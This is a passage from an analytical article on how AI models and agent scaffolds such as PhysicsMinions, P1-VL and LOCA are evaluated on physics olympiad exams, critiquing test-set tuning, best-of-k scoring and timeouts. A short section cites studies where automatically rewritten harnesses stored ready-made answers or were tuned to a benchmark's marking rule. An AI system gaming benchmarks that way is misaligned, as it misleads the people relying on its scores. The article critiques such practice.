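| Intern-S1 (open-weight) | 15.9 | 20.8 | 2 | 6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B (open-weight) | 12.0 | 20.9 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (open-weight) | 9.9 | 12.4 | 0 | 0 |

Every model improved on every exam, 28 improvements in all, which is better evidence for the scaffold than any of the medals. Gemini's results need a little more caution than the others because Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge. *P1-VL* (2026) later added PhysicsMinions to its own physics models.

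Some small score changes look large in medal counts. Without the scaffold, Intern-S1 missed gold by 0.4 marks out of 100 on one regional paper, PanPhO. With the scaffold, it passed the gold line on the Nordic-Baltic paper by 0.3 marks. Gemini won its seventh gold, at the European olympiad, with an average score exactly on the gold line. Qwen improved on all seven papers but won no golds, although its silvers rose from zero to five.

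At IPhO 2025, the scaffold added 8.9 marks for InternVL3.5 and 4.9 for Intern-S1, but only 1.3 for Gemini, which was already above 20. Li and colleagues' SU-01, which also started above 20, gained about as little from Huang and Yang's loop. But Qwen started lowest and gained only 2.5 marks, perhaps because it was also bad at checking its own work.

Better figure reading explains only part of the improvement. The four models' scores also rose by 10 to 19 percentage points on questions with no figure. Intern-S1 gained most on questions that require reading data from a figure, where its score rose from 48% to 63%. Its score on electromagnetism stayed at 64%.

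### Comparison with three simpler methods

Yu, Yao and colleagues also compared PhysicsMinions with three existing ways of using extra model calls.

In the method the researchers call best-of-3, the model sits the whole exam three times and they keep the highest-scoring script. Selecting by official marks makes this pass@3 for whole scripts. PhysicsMinions scored higher without access to the marks, which is more impressive than beating a true best-of-3.

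In Self-MoA, the model writes two solutions, criticises both and merges them into a third. Self-MoA sometimes scored lower than the model alone. The team says that when the two solutions disagree, the model may combine the faulty reasoning from each.

Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own solution three times. It is the closest of the three methods to PhysicsMinions, but it has no separate physics check and doesn't require a solution to pass a check before accepting it. According to the team, only PhysicsMinions produced both consistent gains and better medals.

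The comparison did not give each method the same amount of compute. Best-of-3 takes three calls per question, Self-MoA takes about four, and Self-Refine takes about seven if each criticism and each revision is a separate call. PhysicsMinions takes at least seven and can use three times as many, not counting the calls that read figures. Self-Refine uses nearly as many calls on questions PhysicsMinions solves right away, but far fewer on hard ones. Some of PhysicsMinions' advantage may therefore come from its larger budget rather than its design. A fairer test would have given every method the same number of tokens, for example by letting Self-Refine run for more rounds.

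### Only one of five settings reached gold

The team tried five values of CV with Intern-S1 on IPhO 2025. They measured token use on a single question, about champagne going flat.

| Passes required in a row | Score at IPhO 2025 | Tokens, relative to two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 | not given |
| 2 | 20.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 18.8 | not given |
| 5 | 18.9 | 3.2 |

The scaffold helped at all five settings, beating the bare model's 15.9 by at least 2.5 marks. But only the two-pass setting took Intern-S1 over the gold line of 19.7. The average of the five scores is 19.1, which would be a silver. The system also needed its figure descriptions to reach gold. With the original images, it scored 18.6, which is 2.2 marks lower than with descriptions. Zhao and colleagues found almost no difference between the two on average across twelve models.

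The team adopted two passes because that setting scored highest, then reported the same score as its main result. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. If all five settings were equally good and their three-run averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of one mark, the highest would be 1.16 marks above the true score on average. Intern-S1 cleared the gold line by 1.1 marks. The actual standard deviation is unknown, but solutions to the same problem varied enough that taking the best of four attempts at each problem raised the system's score by 4.7 marks over a single attempt.

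Two passes might really be best, but chance fits the pattern of scores at least as well. If CV is one, a single failure sends the system back to a fresh solution, so a bug report never leads to a repair. The team suspects that at higher values the model overthinks and spoils good solutions. The limit of five rounds could also lower scores, since a system that needs five passes must then succeed in every round. But both explanations for the lower scores above two predict that scores should keep falling as CV rises from three to five, and they rose slightly instead.

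The setting also helped Intern-S1 on the six exams that weren't used to choose it, but by less. The model gained an average of 10% of the available marks on those exams, compared with 17% on IPhO 2025, which was used to choose the setting. InternVL3.5 reached 20.9 on IPhO 2025 with a setting chosen for a different model.

### Tuning on the test exam

Researchers normally avoid this problem by choosing settings on one group of questions and reporting results on another. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which describes an automated search for better harnesses, divides each benchmark once at the start, using one part for the search and the other for the final score. Yu, Yao and colleagues could have done the same with HiPhO by choosing CV on its six exam papers from 2024 and then running IPhO 2025 once. A score of 20.8 would then have been much stronger evidence.

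The harm from tuning on the test exam depends on how much there is to tune. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) measured the effect for settings that control how a model is trained. It found a significant but mild advantage on every benchmark, and the same settings were often best on separate data too. The study recommends that researchers report such tuning openly, and the PhysicsMinions team published the scores for all five values. But even a mild advantage could decide a medal when the margin is about one mark.

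The danger is greater when software rewrites the whole harness in response to scores, because a harness can store answers, while a single setting with five possible values cannot. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gains from such rewriting into overfitting, extra test-time compute and improvement that carries over to other tasks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it attributed 89% of the gain to overfitting. Some of the rewritten harnesses contained ready-made solutions, and the most extreme no longer called a language model. They still scored almost perfectly on tasks held back from the rewriting process, because those tasks followed the same patterns.

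Holding out some exams would not remove every source of bias. *Bad Genius* (2026) points out that a harness can exploit a feature of the whole benchmark and keep its advantage on new tasks. HiPhO's marking rule is such a feature. A scaffold tuned to raise HiPhO scores could end up perfecting final answers and neglecting derivations. A new exam marked under the same rule would not expose this, but human examiners following the official scheme probably would.

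### Fourth out of 406 contestants

Intern-S1 with the PhysicsMinions scaffold scored 26.8 marks at IPhO 2025, which Yu, Yao and colleagues rank fourth among the 406 human contestants. This is a pass@32 score, meaning the system attempted each problem 32 times and only the highest-marked attempt at each counted.

PhysicsMinions had 32 attempts at the exam, whereas a contestant gets one and cannot use marks to choose the best answers. Because its total of 26.8 marks can combine problems from different attempts, the system may never have scored that much in a single attempt. In the comparison with other methods, best-of-3 could not combine answers this way and had to use one complete attempt out of three. The 32 attempts would have taken at least 224 model calls per question, even if every solution had passed its checks immediately.

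Choosing the highest of 32 marks also favours solutions that the judge has overmarked. In the comparison with a human expert, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave 1.6 marks too many on one part of one script. With 32 attempts, an error like that is more likely to end up in the total.

PhysicsMinions averaged 20.8, below the 22.7 that the best bare model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged over eight runs. The paper instead compares that 22.7, which would have ranked 22nd, with PhysicsMinions' best-of-32 score of 26.8. This favors PhysicsMinions, because the best of many attempts is normally higher than an average. The 26.8 does show that Intern-S1 can produce much better solutions than it usually submits.

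## P1-VL, its agent scaffold and a two-hour limit on a rival model

The laboratory behind PhysicsMinions also trained its own open-weight models for olympiad physics and ran them in that scaffold. *P1* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that reads only text, and *P1-VL* followed three months later, in February 2026, with one that also accepts images. On HiPhO's 13 exams, P1-VL averaged 39.3 marks alone and 40.9 with the scaffold, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 40.6. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, with 42.7.

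Whether P1-VL or GPT-5.2 comes second depends on how one averages the exams. Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored much lower, with an average of 30.2. That score is in doubt because a two-hour timeout cut off 9.58% of the model's cases, according to a footnote to the same results.

### Reinforcement learning on old olympiad problems

P1 and P1-VL both started as Qwen3 models from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, about 22 billion of them active for any one token. The team then trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its more successful kinds of attempt are made more likely. P1's training set had 5,065 text-only problems, 4,126 of them from olympiads up to 2023. P1-VL's had 8,033 problems, about two-thirds of them with images. HiPhO uses exams from 2024 and 2025, so the team's training problems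 should not overlap with it, though Alibaba's earlier training data might.

For each problem, the model writes a group of 8 to 32 solutions. A program compares the final answers with the official ones and gives each solution a reward:

R = number of correct answers / number of answers required.

P1-VL's training then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

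Suppose four solutions earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct solution has an advantage of 1.7 and the others have −0.6 each. Training makes solutions like the correct one more likely and solutions like the others less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The team therefore removed problems that a smaller Qwen model solved more than 70% of the time. For P1, the team also removed problems the smaller model never solved. For P1-VL, the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to repair unsolved problems that lacked a figure or a value, and in later stages lowered the 70% cutoff to 50%.

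The reward does not depend on the derivation. HiPhO's marking rule also favours final answers, so we cannot tell from its scores whether P1-VL's derivations improved as much as its answers.

The models' solutions also grew longer during training, and Chen and colleagues raised the large P1's token limit from 48,000 to 80,000 to make room. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from extra test-time compute, even without a scaffold. The team also tracked P1-VL's HiPhO score throughout training. If that score influenced when the team changed settings or stopped training, P1-VL had some of the advantage of tuning on the test exam.

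### Gains from training and from the scaffold

The table gives average marks over the 13 exams, out of a possible 52.9.

| Model | Before physics training | After physics training | With PhysicsMinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, 235 billion parameters | 33.5 | 35.9 | 38.4 |
| P1-VL, 235 billion parameters | 33.9 | 39.3 | 40.9 |
| P1, 30 billion parameters | 29.9 | 32.5 | not reported |
| P1-VL, 30 billion parameters | 29.7 | 35.0 | not reported |

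The large P1-VL gained 5.4 marks from training and 1.6 from the scaffold. The smaller P1-VL gained 5.3 marks from training, which suggests that the method works on more than one model. For the text-only P1, training and the scaffold contributed about equally.

A single exam accounts for over a third of the large P1-VL's gain from training. The model's score on the 2024 paper of PanPhO, a regional contest in southern China, rose from 54.0 to 79.8. Its average gain on the other twelve papers was about 3.7 marks.

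The scaffold's gains were smaller but fairly consistent. P1 improved on all 13 exams and P1-VL on 11, with drops of 0.7 and 0.1 on the other two. Neither model won more medals, since both already had 12 golds and a silver. The scaffold recovered about 15% of the marks P1 had missed and 12% of those P1-VL had, a similar share to SU-01's checking loop at IPhO 2025. So P1-VL gained fewer marks partly because it had fewer left to gain.

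The team does not report a score for the original Qwen model inside the scaffold, so how much of the gain is credited to training and how much to the scaffold depends on which was added first. Training and the scaffold's checking probably fix some of the same mistakes, so if the scaffold had come first, it might have added more than 1.6 marks and training less than 5.4.

P1-VL without a scaffold, at 39.3, also beat the older P1 with its scaffold, at 38.4. *P1-VL* overstates this result by treating it as proof that a model's own visual reasoning can surpass a scaffold. P1-VL led by about 12 marks in total, and its lead on PanPhO 2024 was 12.8, so the two were practically level across the other twelve papers. P1 was also at a disadvantage on questions with figures, because it can't read images and Chen and colleagues had switched off the part of the scaffold that describes them. Still, P1-VL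 matched the older system with one call per question, whereas PhysicsMinions needs at least seven.

### A lead of 3.7 marks out of 687

P1-VL with PhysicsMinions beat GPT-5.2 by an average of 0.3 marks per exam, or 3.7 marks over all 13 exams. The next table adds up the two years of each competition, except for the Asian olympiad (APhO), which has only one exam.

| Competition | Marks available | P1-VL with PhysicsMinions | GPT-5.2 | Difference |
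|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPhO | 58.7 | 47.9 | 47.8 | +0.1 |
| APhO (Asian) | 30.0 | 27.1 | 28.4 | −1.3 |
| EuPhO (European) | 57.0 | 36.6 | 39.6 | −3.0 |
| NBPhO (Nordic-Baltic) | 93.5 | 64.4 | 72.9 | −8.5 |
| PanPhO (southern China) | 198.0 | 149.8 | 142.3 | +7.5 |
| PanMechanics (southern China) | 200.0 | 160.8 | 149.9 | +10.9 |
| F=MA (American) | 50.0 | 44.9 | 46.9 | −2.0 |
| Total | 687.2 | 531.5 | 527.8 | +3.7 |

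GPT-5.2 scored higher than P1-VL on eight of the 13 papers. P1-VL's lead comes from the four PanPhO and PanMechanics papers, where it was 18.4 marks ahead. It was 14.7 marks behind on the other nine.

Those four papers have so much influence because they make up 58% of the available marks. Each is worth about 100 marks, compared with about 30 for an international paper. The weighting has little to do with difficulty. Yu and colleagues class the IPhO, APhO and EuPhO as hard, PanPhO as medium and PanMechanics as easy. But IPhO 2025 spreads its 29.4 marks over 39 questions, an average of 0.75 each, while PanMechanics 2025 has 23 questions that average 4.3. The average question on the easy exam therefore counts nearly six times as much as the average question on the hard one. P1-VL's lead over GPT-5.2 is worth less than one average PanMechanics 2025 question, and the results have no error bars.

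The two entries also had different harnesses. GPT-5.2 ran without a scaffold at "high" reasoning effort, while NVIDIA's model page *moonshotai kimi k2 5* lists results for GPT-5.2 at a setting called "xhigh". The February results suggest that effort can matter more than the scaffold did here. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B averaged 28.7 with five golds when no setting was stated, and 32.4 with twelve golds at high effort.

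GPT-5.2 would need only 0.3 more marks on average to draw level. PhysicsMinions added 1.6 marks for P1-VL and 2.5 for P1, so using it with GPT-5.2 would probably have put that model ahead. The comparison shows that an open-weight model with a scaffold can score about as well on this benchmark as a proprietary model without one. It gives little reason to think P1-VL is the better model, since GPT-5.2 leads by 1.3 marks when neither uses a scaffold.

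These models were also overtaken quickly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 25.2 out of 30 on IPhO 2025 in the February results. By August, Zhao and colleagues had measured its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 29.45 with their own harness.

### Three rankings from the same scores

In *ScienceArena*, Zhao and colleagues average percentages rather than raw marks, so that every exam counts equally. HiPhO's official leaderboard, PhyArena, ranks by gold medals, then silver, then bronze, and breaks ties by the IPhO 2025 score. The table applies both averages and the medal ranking to the February scores.

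| System | Average marks | Average percentage | Gold medals | IPhO 2025 | Place by medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 84.0% | 13 | 25.2 | 1 |
| P1-VL with PhysicsMinions | 40.9 | 77.9% | 12 | 22.1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.6 | 79.6% | 12 | 22.3 | 4 |
| P1-VL | 39.3 | about 75% | 12 | 21.0 | 7 |
| P1 with PhysicsMinions | 38.4 | 75.0% | 12 | 23.2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.7 | 75.3% | 12 | 22.7 | 3 |
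| P1 | 35.9 | 70.6% | 12 | 21.2 | 6 |

When each exam counts equally, GPT-5.2 moves ahead of P1-VL with its PhysicsMinions scaffold by 1.7 percentage points. P1-VL alone, the older P1 with its scaffold, and Gemini 2.5 Pro score almost the same. When the systems are ranked by medals, P1-VL with PhysicsMinions drops to fifth, behind the older P1 system.

Equal weighting also has a flaw, because it counts the six questions of EuPhO 2025 as much as the 47 of PanPhO 2025. The medal rule hides large differences above the gold line, so one exam determines most of the order. Gemini 3 Pro comes first under all three rules, but second place changes with the rule. Chen and colleagues ordered their November table by medals and their February table by average marks. The *P1-VL* abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still ranks the scaffolded system second overall.

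### The missing tenth of Kimi-K2-Thinking's runs

Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks 21st by average marks in the February results. Its scores and the footnote about its timeout are identical to those in the November paper, so the team appears to have reused them without running the model again.

The footnote's 9.58% is probably a share of individual attempts rather than questions. HiPhO has 360 questions, and no whole number of them gives that percentage. The team ran each question eight times, for a total of 2,880 attempts, and 276 of those is 9.58%.

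Neither paper explains how the team scored the unfinished attempts. They most likely received zeros, because a reasoning model that runs out of time while still thinking hasn't written a solution to mark. The documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit with its own version of the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, warns that an answer cut off early scores near zero "for reasons unrelated to physics ability", but EvalScope isn't the P1 team's software. If the team left unfinished attempts out of the average, 30.2 is already the average for the finished ones and needs no correction.

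Suppose that the team did record zeros and that every attempt carries the same number of marks. If Kimi would have earned a share q of the marks on the missing attempts, its average would have been

30.2 + 0.0958 × 52.9 × q, or about 30.2 + 5.1q.

If Kimi had had the same success rate on its missing attempts as on its finished ones, about 63%, it would have averaged 33.4 and ranked 15th instead of 21st. Full marks on every missing attempt would have raised its average to 35.3, level with OpenAI's o3 in 11th place. The missing questions were probably harder than average, because models tend to write more when they are stuck. With a 30% success rate on the missing attempts, Kimi would have averaged 31.7 and risen only about two places.

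Without the timeouts, Kimi's medals would change more than its average score. Kimi won six golds and missed three others by less than a mark, on IPhO 2025, APhO 2025 and PanPhO 2024. If the timeouts had reduced every exam score by the same 9.58%, correcting for that would give it 11 golds. On EuPhO 2025 it scored 5.2, 0.6 marks below the bronze cutoff. One attempt at an average question on that exam is worth 0.6 marks in the final score, so a single timeout could have kept Kimi from winning bronze.

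### Where the timeouts may have fallen

The estimates of 33.4 and 35.3 weight all attempts equally, but the average question is worth about 0.7 marks on APhO 2025 and 4.8 on EuPhO 2025. The same number of timeouts could therefore lower Kimi's average score by much less than five marks, or by considerably more, depending on which exams they affected.

The papers do not break the timeouts down by exam, but Kimi's scores hint at where some may have occurred. A rough comparison is Moonshot's earlier Kimi-K2-Instruct, which does not reason at length before answering. As expected, Kimi-K2-Thinking beat it on eight of the 13 exams, but on PanMechanics 2025 it scored 47.3 against the earlier model's 65.9. That exam is in the easiest category, so the 18.6-mark gap seems more likely to come from missing answers than from wrong ones. If many of the timeouts fell there, where an average question is worth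 4.3 marks, the equal-weight estimate is too low.

Kimi-K2-Thinking also did worse than its predecessor on APhO 2025, EuPhO 2025 and both Nordic-Baltic papers. Giving it the older model's scores on all five exams would raise its average to 32.7, again enough for 15th place. This is only a rough check, because some of Kimi's low scores may not be due to timeouts. Other reasoning models did badly on EuPhO 2025 with no reported timeout.

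A list of the 276 unfinished attempts, with the question and token count for each, would settle most of this, and rerunning them without the two-hour limit would settle the rest.

### Output length, serving speed and queues

A single response takes roughly

time = waiting time + tokens written / tokens per second.

The model largely determines how many tokens it writes. The other two quantities depend on the hardware, the software that runs the model, and how many other requests the server is handling.

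Kimi-K2-Thinking used 140 million tokens on the standard set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That was more than any earlier model and about twice as many as GPT-5, according to the company's report, *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025). Moonshot itself set generous limits for the model, allowing 96,000 thinking tokens per question on several tests and 128,000 on a set of olympiad-style mathematics questions, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the hosting company DeepInfra's page for the model.

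Moonshot offered the model through a cheap, slow service and a faster one called turbo. Artificial Analysis measured them at about 8 and 50 tokens a second.

| | Standard service | Turbo service |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8 tokens a second | 50 tokens a second |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.50 | $8 |
| Tokens in two hours | 57,600 | 360,000 |
| Time for 96,000 tokens | 3 hours 20 minutes | 32 minutes |
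| Time for 128,000 tokens | 4 hours 27 minutes | 43 minutes |

A 96,000-token solution would finish comfortably on the turbo service but fail on the standard one, so the score would differ even if the model and the text were identical.

The P1 papers don't name the service they used, but the timeout gives some information about its speed. Kimi-K2-Thinking can handle at most about 256,000 tokens at once, including the question, so a response still unfinished after two hours must have averaged below about 36 tokens a second, counting any waiting time. At the turbo service's measured speed, even the longest possible response would finish in about an hour and a half. The unfinished attempts must therefore have run more slowly than that or spent a long time in a queue.

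A team that sends hundreds of questions at once may overload its own server, so that each response slows down or waits in a queue. Connections can also fail while the model is still working. The *Quick Start* guide for SciEvalKit, another evaluation toolkit, recommends receiving a slow model's output piece by piece so that the connection doesn't time out before the answer is complete.

Moonshot acknowledged in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its paper on a later model, that systems such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which carry out hundreds of steps in sequence, have "unacceptable latency". It proposed running several agents in parallel instead.

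### When a time limit is part of the test

A test should include a time limit when speed is part of what the evaluators want to measure. For example, a system that needs three days for the IMO has not met the contestants' conditions. Someone choosing a model for customers who will wait one minute should count a late answer as a failure. In such cases the evaluators should test the model together with the service that runs it, and the result applies to both.

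HiPhO's exam scores, by contrast, are meant to compare models' ability in physics, and the two-hour limit per question doesn't correspond to any olympiad rule. Students had less than eight minutes for each of the IPhO 2025 questions in HiPhO, so Kimi had plenty of time by that standard. But the footnote mentions a time limit only for Kimi, and the general protocol sets the token limit as high as each model permits, so whether Kimi could use all its tokens depended on the speed of its server.

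A limit in tokens would be fairer for this purpose. It would still penalise a model that writes too much, but a faster server would not raise the score. Teams that need a time limit for practical reasons can rerun unfinished attempts on faster hardware. If that costs too much, they can report one score that counts unfinished attempts as zero and another that leaves them out. The second score may be too high, because it excludes the questions that took the model longest.

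This problem is more common with open-weight models and also easier to fix. Any company can host them, so two evaluators may get very different speeds from the same weights. But an evaluator who suspects a slow server can switch to another, whereas a proprietary model's owner controls how it runs.

The limit also matters for comparisons with scaffolds. Most of PhysicsMinions' calls can start only after the previous one finishes. Even a solution that passes every check at the first attempt needs seven calls. At 10,000 tokens each and Kimi's slower speed of 8 tokens a second, those calls would take almost two and a half hours, so the solution could miss a two-hour limit per question. *P1-VL* reports no time limit for its scaffolded system.

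## Several scaffolds compared on the Chinese Physics Olympiad 2025

*Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods fairly by keeping the model, exam and marking the same. Each method used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer the theory exam of the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad (CPhO), a national competition for secondary-school students. The paper's own scaffold, LOCA, scored 313 out of 320, compared with 282 for a direct prompt. The second-best method, a single prompt that included worked examples, scored 302.

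The exam has seven problems. The sixth is worth 50 points and the others are worth 45 each. The subjects include small oscillations near a Lagrangian point and electric shielding in a plasma. Three problems have figures, but contestants don't have to read measurements from them, unlike at IPhO 2025, so the exam mostly tests long derivations. Jian and colleagues ran their tests soon after the exam came out in October 2025. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, so the model is very unlikely to have been trained on the questions.

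### How LOCA checks a derivation

LOCA, short for "logical chain augmentation", uses one model in several roles. An interpretation agent first rewrites the problem as a list of variables, constraints, initial and boundary conditions, and quantities to find, without trying to solve it. Every later call works from this list.

The model then drafts a solution, and an augmentation agent rewrites the draft as a chain of small steps, filling in any algebra the draft skipped. Each step consists of a principle (a physical law, a mathematical identity or a condition in the problem) and a derivation that applies the principle to what came before. In a collision problem, for example, the principle might be conservation of momentum, and the derivation would substitute the masses and speeds.

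In LOCA, two reviewers check every step, one for the principle and one for the derivation. They assume that all earlier steps are right, so the checks can run in parallel. Huang and Yang's verifier, by contrast, reads a whole proof in one call.

A solution passes a round only if both reviewers accept every step. Otherwise, the augmentation agent receives all the complaints together and revises the solution. The loop ends after a set number of passes in a row or a set total of failures.

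Under this rule, one false alarm is enough to fail a correct solution. One of LOCA's solutions had at least 23 steps, which means at least 46 verdicts in each round. If each reviewer wrongly rejected a correct step 1% of the time, independently, a perfect solution would pass all 46 verdicts with probability 0.99^46, or 63%. Jian and colleagues don't give up on a solution after one failure, since the reviewer may have been wrong.

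### Nine methods with the same model

Direct prompting takes the model's answer from a single call. Chain-of-thought prompting also uses one call. The zero-shot version adds an instruction to reason step by step, and the few-shot version adds worked examples.

The other methods in the comparison use more calls to the model. In Tree of Thoughts, the model explores alternative next steps, evaluates them and backtracks from poor ones. Jian and colleagues made the tree four levels deep. Graph of Thoughts also lets branches merge. In multi-agent debate, two copies of the model propose solutions and criticise each other's over three rounds. In Self-Refine, which the PhysicsMinions team also tested, the model criticises and revises its own solution. *Physics Supernova* (2025) gives an agent external tools for physics problems.

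| Method, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Score out of 320 | Change from direct prompting | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA | 313 | +31 | 2.2% |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 302 | +20 | 5.6% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 300 | +18 | 6.3% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 295 | +13 | 7.8% |
| Multi-agent debate | 292 | +10 | 8.8% |
| Physics Supernova | 292 | +10 | 8.8% |
| Self-Refine | 288 | +6 | 10% |
| Direct prompting | 282 | – | 12% |
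| Graph of Thoughts | 258 | −24 | 19% |
| Best human contestant | 204 | −78 | 36% |

Most of the methods beat direct prompting, but more calls did not reliably raise the score. Debate, Self-Refine and Physics Supernova all did worse than zero-shot chain-of-thought, which adds one instruction to a single call. The score rose by 13 points with that instruction, which is surprising because Gemini 2.5 Pro already reasons at length before it answers. Most of the rise came from problem 4, where the score went from 33 to 45. Some of the rise is probably chance. Jian and colleagues report one score per method with no measure of spread, so chance may also explain part of LOCA's 11-point lead over few-shot prompting.

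Graph of Thoughts scored lower than direct prompting because of problem 3, where it lost 25 points and direct prompting earned full marks. On the other six problems, the two methods scored 238 and 237 points.

LOCA earned full marks on six problems, and at least one rival matched it on each of them. On problem 6, debate scored 44 and LOCA 43. Picking the best rival solution to each problem after seeing the marks would have given 314 points, one more than LOCA. This suggests that Gemini could already solve nearly everything on the exam, and that LOCA's achievement was to get almost all of it right in a single set of answers, though the 314 total, like pass@k, is not an exam result.

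The ranking may not hold for other models, because Jian and colleagues ran the other scaffolds and the chain-of-thought prompts only with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did compare LOCA with direct prompting on GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6. LOCA raised the scores of all four, Doubao's by 35 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on IPhO 2025, it raised the score from 26.4 to 28.6 out of 30.

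### Error rates near full marks

Jian and colleagues emphasise the error rate, which is the share of points lost:

error rate = (320 − score) / 320.

When scores are close to the maximum, the share of lost points recovered is more informative than the score itself. LOCA raised Gemini's score by only 11%, but it recovered 31 of the 38 points lost with direct prompting, or 82%. That is a far larger share than PhysicsMinions recovered for the P1 models. Readers who want to rely on a system's derivations care about how much it still gets wrong, and with LOCA, Gemini lost only 7 points.

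Comparing error rates can also make a small difference look large. LOCA lost 61% fewer points than few-shot prompting, but the difference is only 11 points out of 320, six of them from problem 7. If LOCA had lost those six points too, its score would have fallen by 2%, but its error rate would have nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.1%. The same loss would have raised direct prompting's error rate only from 11.9% to 13.8%. Marking mistakes also change a low error rate proportionally more. If LOCA's score were off by three points, its true error rate would be 1.3% or 3.1%.

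Jian and colleagues wrote their own marking scheme, with guidance from the committee that set the exam. They used it for every script, so the scores are comparable within the study. But they describe no blind or outside marking, and one of the nine methods, LOCA, was theirs. They have published the solutions, so others can mark them again. They give no token counts and acknowledge that they put peak performance ahead of computational efficiency, so LOCA's lead over the other scaffolds may come partly from using more compute.

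### Checking one step at a time

Jian and colleagues replaced parts of LOCA one at a time to see which mattered. The score fell from 313 to 308 when they used an ordinary refinement step instead of structured augmentation. It fell to 302 when they simplified the reviewers' instructions, and also when the reviewers read the whole solution at once. Either change to the review left LOCA scoring no higher than a prompt with worked examples.

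A step from the plasma problem shows the advantage of checking one step at a time. The solution assumed that the ions' inertia was negligible. A reviewer given only this step compared the problem's frequency of 1 GHz with the roughly 15 MHz at which a proton would circle in the magnetic field, and rejected the assumption. A reviewer given the whole solution approved it as a standard approximation.

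The seven points LOCA lost were all on problem 6, about the Yarkovsky effect, the slight push that a rotating asteroid gets from the heat it radiates. The reviewers correctly flagged that the formula for this force lacked a proper derivation. While fixing this, the augmentation agent added a missing factor of two-thirds but dropped the minus sign, which reversed the force's direction, and the reviewers didn't detect the error.

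The other mistake was in arithmetic, and a calculator would have caught it. LOCA evaluated 4 × (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) × 177.5³ as 1,266 instead of about 1.27. It then concluded that the effect is stronger on iron asteroids than on stony ones. With the correct value, its formula gives an effect about 13 times stronger on the stony ones. Gemini almost always gets this product right when that is its only task, but it made the same mistake again when Jian and colleagues asked it to check the whole step.

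### SciAgent

LOCA is built for physics, whereas *SciAgent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold for several sciences. That scaffold scored 264 on the same exam, also with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A coordinator judges each problem's subject and difficulty and passes it to one of four "workers", one each for olympiad mathematics, olympiad physics, olympiad chemistry and general exam questions.

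Each worker has its own sub-agents. The mathematics worker uses a loop much like Huang and Yang's. The physics worker alternates between reasoning, taking an action such as running code or examining a figure, and reading the result. In chemistry, one sub-agent recognises molecules and another checks SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. SciAgent scored 36 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and full marks on that year's IMC. Li, Wu and colleagues give no total for chemistry and say the system has not reached gold level there.

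SciAgent's 264 is far above the 199 that its developers list as the highest score by a human gold medallist, but 18 points below what Jian and colleagues measured for the same model with a direct prompt. The two teams marked differently, so the gap does not prove that the scaffold did harm. An LLM judge marked SciAgent's solutions against the official scheme, and human experts then checked the anonymised scores but did not re-mark the solutions. A score for Gemini alone under the same marking would show whether SciAgent helped, but Li, Wu and colleagues report neither that nor token counts. A physics exam is also a weak test of the coordinator, which has little to decide when every problem is about physics.

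In their appendix, Li, Wu and colleagues compare SciAgent with a direct call to Gemini, but only on one question, worth 0.5 points, from IPhO 2024. The task was to use Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to find the frequency spread Γ of light from an atom whose excited state lasts for a time τ. SciAgent took the product of the uncertainties in energy and time to be about ħ, the reduced Planck constant, and got the official answer, Γ ≈ 1/τ. Gemini used the lower limit of ħ/2 and got 1/(2τ). The researchers treat Gemini's answer as a failure of the direct approach. But the principle gives only an estimate here, and 1/(2τ) is the standard half-width of such a spectral line. The two answers differ in convention, so the example is poor evidence that the scaffold reasons better.

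### Newer models without a scaffold

By 2026, bare models were approaching LOCA's score. Zhao and colleagues gave the CPhO paper one part at a time to Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. It scored 302.1, the same as the older model had scored with few-shot prompting. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, scored 307.0. At face value, a bare model had made up 25 points of LOCA's 31-point lead within a year of Gemini 2.5 Pro's release.

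But the two studies' marks are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues tested fourteen models, all newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet only four beat the 282 points that Jian and colleagues recorded for it. If this is because Zhao and colleagues marked more strictly, the new models may have come even closer to LOCA than the totals suggest. The totals also depend heavily on the harness and the run. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 242.4 when it had to answer each whole problem at once, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 271.6 in another comparison that also presented the problems part by part.

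The newer scores may be inflated by exposure to the exam, since the questions and solutions were public before any of these models came out. Zhao and colleagues therefore present them as results on a public exam and don't guarantee that the problems were new to the models. Memorization probably doesn't fully explain the scores, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 29.75 out of 30 on IPhO 2026, which was held five months after the model's release.

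By mid-2026, LOCA's lead over the best bare models had therefore shrunk to between six and eleven points, or less if Zhao and colleagues marked more strictly. LOCA might still improve a newer model, and a run with Gemini 3.1 Pro on an unpublished exam would test that. It could not repeat its 31-point gain on CPhO 2025, because a model that already scores 302 can gain at most 18 more points.

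## Different scores on the same exam, the International Physics Olympiad 2025

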